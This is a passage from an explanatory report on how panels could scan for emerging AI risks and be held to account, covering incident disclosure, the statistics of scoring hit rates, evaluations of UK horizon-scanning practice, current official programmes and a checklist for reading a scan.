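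The indicator also depends on disclosure. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in Britain's approach to AI. Until companies have to report incidents, a low count could mean that their tests are safe or that they aren't disclosing what happened. The judges decide six months after the deadline to allow for late disclosures.

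Experts in the Delphi study of 24 AI risks gave the most responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and much less to users and the public. They considered an organisation's duty to act, its ability to do so and how far it contributed to the harm. A record needs to be more specific than those categories, so that it identifies someone who can be contacted.

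### How evidence accumulates

One scan can't establish a panel's hit rate with much precision. Suppose that 60% of the published issues materialise. The 95% Wilson interval narrows slowly as the organisers add scans:

| Scans | Issues | Materialised | 95% interval | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 9 | 36% to 80% | about 22 points |
| 2 | 30 | 18 | 42% to 75% | about 17 points |
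| 5 | 75 | 45 | 49% to 70% | about 11 points |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 52% to 67% | about 8 points |

After one scan, the share of issues the panel gets right could still be anywhere from little more than a third to most of them. Five scans would halve the margin of error, but if the organisers run one each year from 2027 with two-year deadlines, they will not have all 75 verdicts until 2033.

These figures assume that the issues are independent, which AI issues rarely are. If the outcomes of any two issues had a correlation of only 0.05, 75 issues would be equivalent to about 16 independent ones under the formula for the effective number of questions, and the margin would return to about 22 points. The organisers can reduce this problem by choosing issues with different causes and not publishing several versions of the same concern about agents.

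Scoring the other shortlisted issues too would test calibration much better than scoring the published issues alone. With 35 issues from each workshop and ten from each scan's earlier cuts, five scans would provide 225 probabilities to check, though the same warning about shared causes applies.

### Whether decision-makers use the results

An accurate scan is of little use if nobody reads it. The most detailed recent evidence comes from the Bank of England's *IEO evaluation of horizon scanning* (2025). The Bank's Independent Evaluation Office interviewed more than 75 staff and 21 outside organisations, surveyed the people who produce scans, watched committees discuss them and examined ten years of the Bank's work on AI and geopolitics.

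The evaluators found that the Bank did a lot of horizon scanning with little coordination. It had no common definition of the practice, and its teams looked from one to 100 years ahead, most commonly two to five. Their work influenced policy more than decisions about staffing or strategy. Staff sometimes did not know what other teams had produced, partly because teams stored their work in many places. The evaluators recommended a central library and thought access to old scans mattered at least as much as sharing new ones.

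They also wanted committees to spend more time on scans, perhaps at separate meetings. Some outside organisations suggested that the chair let someone trained in scanning lead the discussion. Practitioners said that a scan should challenge decision-makers more than reassure them, which is difficult when the scan is one item on a routine agenda.

The UK government's *Review of Cross-Government Horizon Scanning*, written more than a decade earlier, explained more bluntly why officials ignored scans. Analysts often chose their own subjects with little idea of who would use the results. Their reports were long and poorly presented, and rarely explained what the findings meant for policy. Earlier attempts at reform had not lasted. The review proposed that the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, take charge of scanning and meet a group of departmental heads each term to decide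 what to do about the findings.

Its definition of horizon scanning would not suit AI, however. It covered only developments "beyond the Parliamentary term", which can last five years, so it would exclude most of the questions in a two-year AI scan.

Neither document shows that scanning improves decisions. The Bank's evaluators examined structures and processes, and deliberately did not assess particular judgements or the decisions that followed. The government review listed as an assumption that the benefits of scanning outweigh the drawbacks when it informs strategy. Both relied heavily on the opinions of people involved in the work, who may overestimate its value.

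Still, the complaints are consistent enough to act on. Each issue should fit on one page and name the person who would have to respond. Before the scan begins, that person should agree to reply in writing to every relevant issue within three months, saying whether they will act, wait for the early indicator or do nothing, and why. The replies would show whether anyone used the scan, and would later help judges decide whether a threat was real and who stopped it.

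### Current official programmes

No official AI programme appears to follow all these steps. The closest in name is the first Emerging Technology Horizon Scan from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA issues first Emerging Technology Horizon Scan 2026* (2026), the scan describes three plausible ways that technologies could combine to affect consumers, firms and markets, and highlights early signals of new risks. It resembles a set of scenarios more than a list of dated forecasts.

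The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its AI scenarios widely. The 2026 edition assumes the British government does not intervene, which makes it convenient for comparing policies. But it gives no probabilities, so judges could not measure its accuracy.

Other official bodies mainly assess existing evidence. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes a review of AI's opportunities and risks across seven areas, from economics to child safety. The UN panel warned that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, which is a good argument for adding a horizon scan to its work. The International AI Safety Report has a similar role, and its advisory panel gave only technical feedback (Bengio, 2026). In its factsheet on the AI Security Institute's trends report, the British government says that the report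 will inform policy and that the institute's test results feed into daily contact with AI companies. This gives the work a clear route to decision-makers, but the factsheet only describes how the government intends to use the work and does not evaluate it.

The best existing model for the forecasting part is an unofficial one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It is due to run for three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. It includes 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. But the institute supplies the questions, so the panel is not designed to discover issues the organisers have overlooked. A government could run its own open call and workshop, then pay a panel like this to forecast the issues that emerge.

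### Checklist for reading someone else's scan

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does each issue state what would have to happen, and by when? | Treat it as a subject to investigate, not a forecast. |
| Does it have a probability? | Don't read a high rank as "likely". |
| Are deaths, money and other harms separate? | Find out which one the panel had in mind before quoting the result. |
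| Are the issues distinct? | Don't add up their probabilities or count them as separate dangers. |
| Did the rules allow well-known and very unlikely dangers? | Read a list of known risks as well. |
| Did the panel include people who deal with the victims of AI harms? | Ask some of them what is missing. |
| Are the panel's answers less than six months old? | Check which questions events have already settled. |
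| Can you see the rejected issues? | Don't take a high hit rate as proof of skill. |
| Has someone outside the panel agreed to check every issue on a fixed date? | Save a copy and write your own criteria now. |
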